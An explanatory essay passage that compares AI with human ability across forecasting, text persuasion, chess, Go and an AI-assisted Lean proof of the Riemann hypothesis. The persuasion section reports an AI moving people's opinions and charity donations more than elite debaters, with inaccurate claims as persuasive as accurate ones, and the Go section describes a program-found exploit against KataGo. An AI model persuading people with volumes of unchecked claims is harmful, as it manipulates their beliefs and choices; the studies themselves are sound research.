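Astral Codex Ten then guesses how good a forecaster could become, using three earlier improvements as guides: the gain from simple models to prediction markets, the gain from ordinary superforecasters to an elite team called Samotsvety, and chess programs' lead over people. If a market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 percent, depending on the guide. Astral Codex Ten calls these conversions rough, but they show how AI could be clearly better than every human forecaster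 and still be unable to see the future in any dramatic way.

### Persuasion against people's interests

AI is clearly ahead of people at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 conversations in which people chatted with either a human or an AI. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and the researchers measured the other person's opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. The human persuaders included elite debaters and professional canvassers, and they competed for cash prizes.

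AI moved opinions by about 14 points, about 6 points more than the elite debaters did. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, moved opinions by 7 points, and AI again did 6 points better. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at important moments, but they still moved opinions by 4 points less than it did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was. Accurate and inaccurate claims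 were about equally persuasive.

This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard speed as irrelevant in most areas and chose persuasion as an area where people are near the limit. People evidently aren't near it in text conversations about policy. The result might differ in face-to-face conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

Their prediction, however, is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice. The last experiment comes closer to testing this, because each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, although the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years.

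Giving away part of £1 is a very weak test of acting against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an experiment in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity. They called that cost small and pointed out that people often donate willingly. The new experiment put a twentieth as much at stake. It shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. It doesn't show whether AI is better than a skilled human at talking someone into a ruinous investment or a dangerous act, which researchers could hardly test ethically.

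The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

All of these experiments compare AI with people working alone. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text, and even the coached debaters had no help during the conversation. A canvasser who could send an AI's messages would presumably have been as persuasive as the AI, but only because the AI wrote them.

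### Chess, Go and the Riemann hypothesis

Chess gives a rough measure of how far humans are from the best possible play. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put the human ahead again. According to Astral Codex Ten, programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. The best human players must therefore be at least that far from perfect play, and probably further, since programs are still improving. Nobody in 1996 could have measured this distance by studying human games alone.

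Go programs are also far stronger than people, but they have had surprising weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading program called KataGo in 14 of 15 games. He played without a computer's help during the games, but he used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's mistakes. This is a good example of Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since he beat a normally superhuman AI by learning from another one.

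Mathematics is a harder case for those who claim that humans are already near the top, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is correct. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the formal language Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the proof.

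Working with the AI model Claude, Alpöge succeeded where mathematicians without AI had failed for 167 years. How much each contributed is less clear. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, and people may need years to understand the ideas.

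Other results come closer to AI working alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A person still chose the questions but supplied little of the reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor could count mathematics among their few exceptions, as they do chess, because it has exact rules and a computer can check each step without an experiment. But mathematics is also one of the subjects in which people most admire human intelligence, and physics and engineering depend on it. Each exception like this makes it harder to argue that people are near the limit in most kinds of thinking.

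### How large and how general is the advantage?

Chess programs surpassed humans decades ago, which is enough to refute the claim that nothing can exceed human ability. Persuasion in text and the results in mathematics are further exceptions, involving tasks that depend on language and new ideas. Human ability is therefore not a general ceiling, though particular tasks can still have ceilings near it, as geopolitical forecasting might.

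| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AI against people alone | AI wins even with a handicap of 2.4 pawns |
| Persuasion in text | AI against people alone, some of them coached with AI beforehand | AI clearly ahead |
| Forecasting world events | AI against professional forecasters | No clear difference |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician using AI, after 167 years of attempts without it | Proved |

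These results can't be combined into one figure for how far AI is ahead. Pawns, points of opinion and Brier scores have no common unit, and a proof is either correct or not. The results also don't show how many other tasks would turn out the same way, because researchers tend to choose tasks they can score.

Ordinary professional work is harder to score, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the easiest tasks to test are often the least like it. They point out that the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent, mostly tests knowledge of the law, whereas preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI can't learn it just by reading.

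These are reasons to expect slower progress in such work, and to distrust exam scores as a measure of it. They don't show that AI must stop at the human level, because an AI that gained experience on the job could pick up unwritten knowledge as people do.
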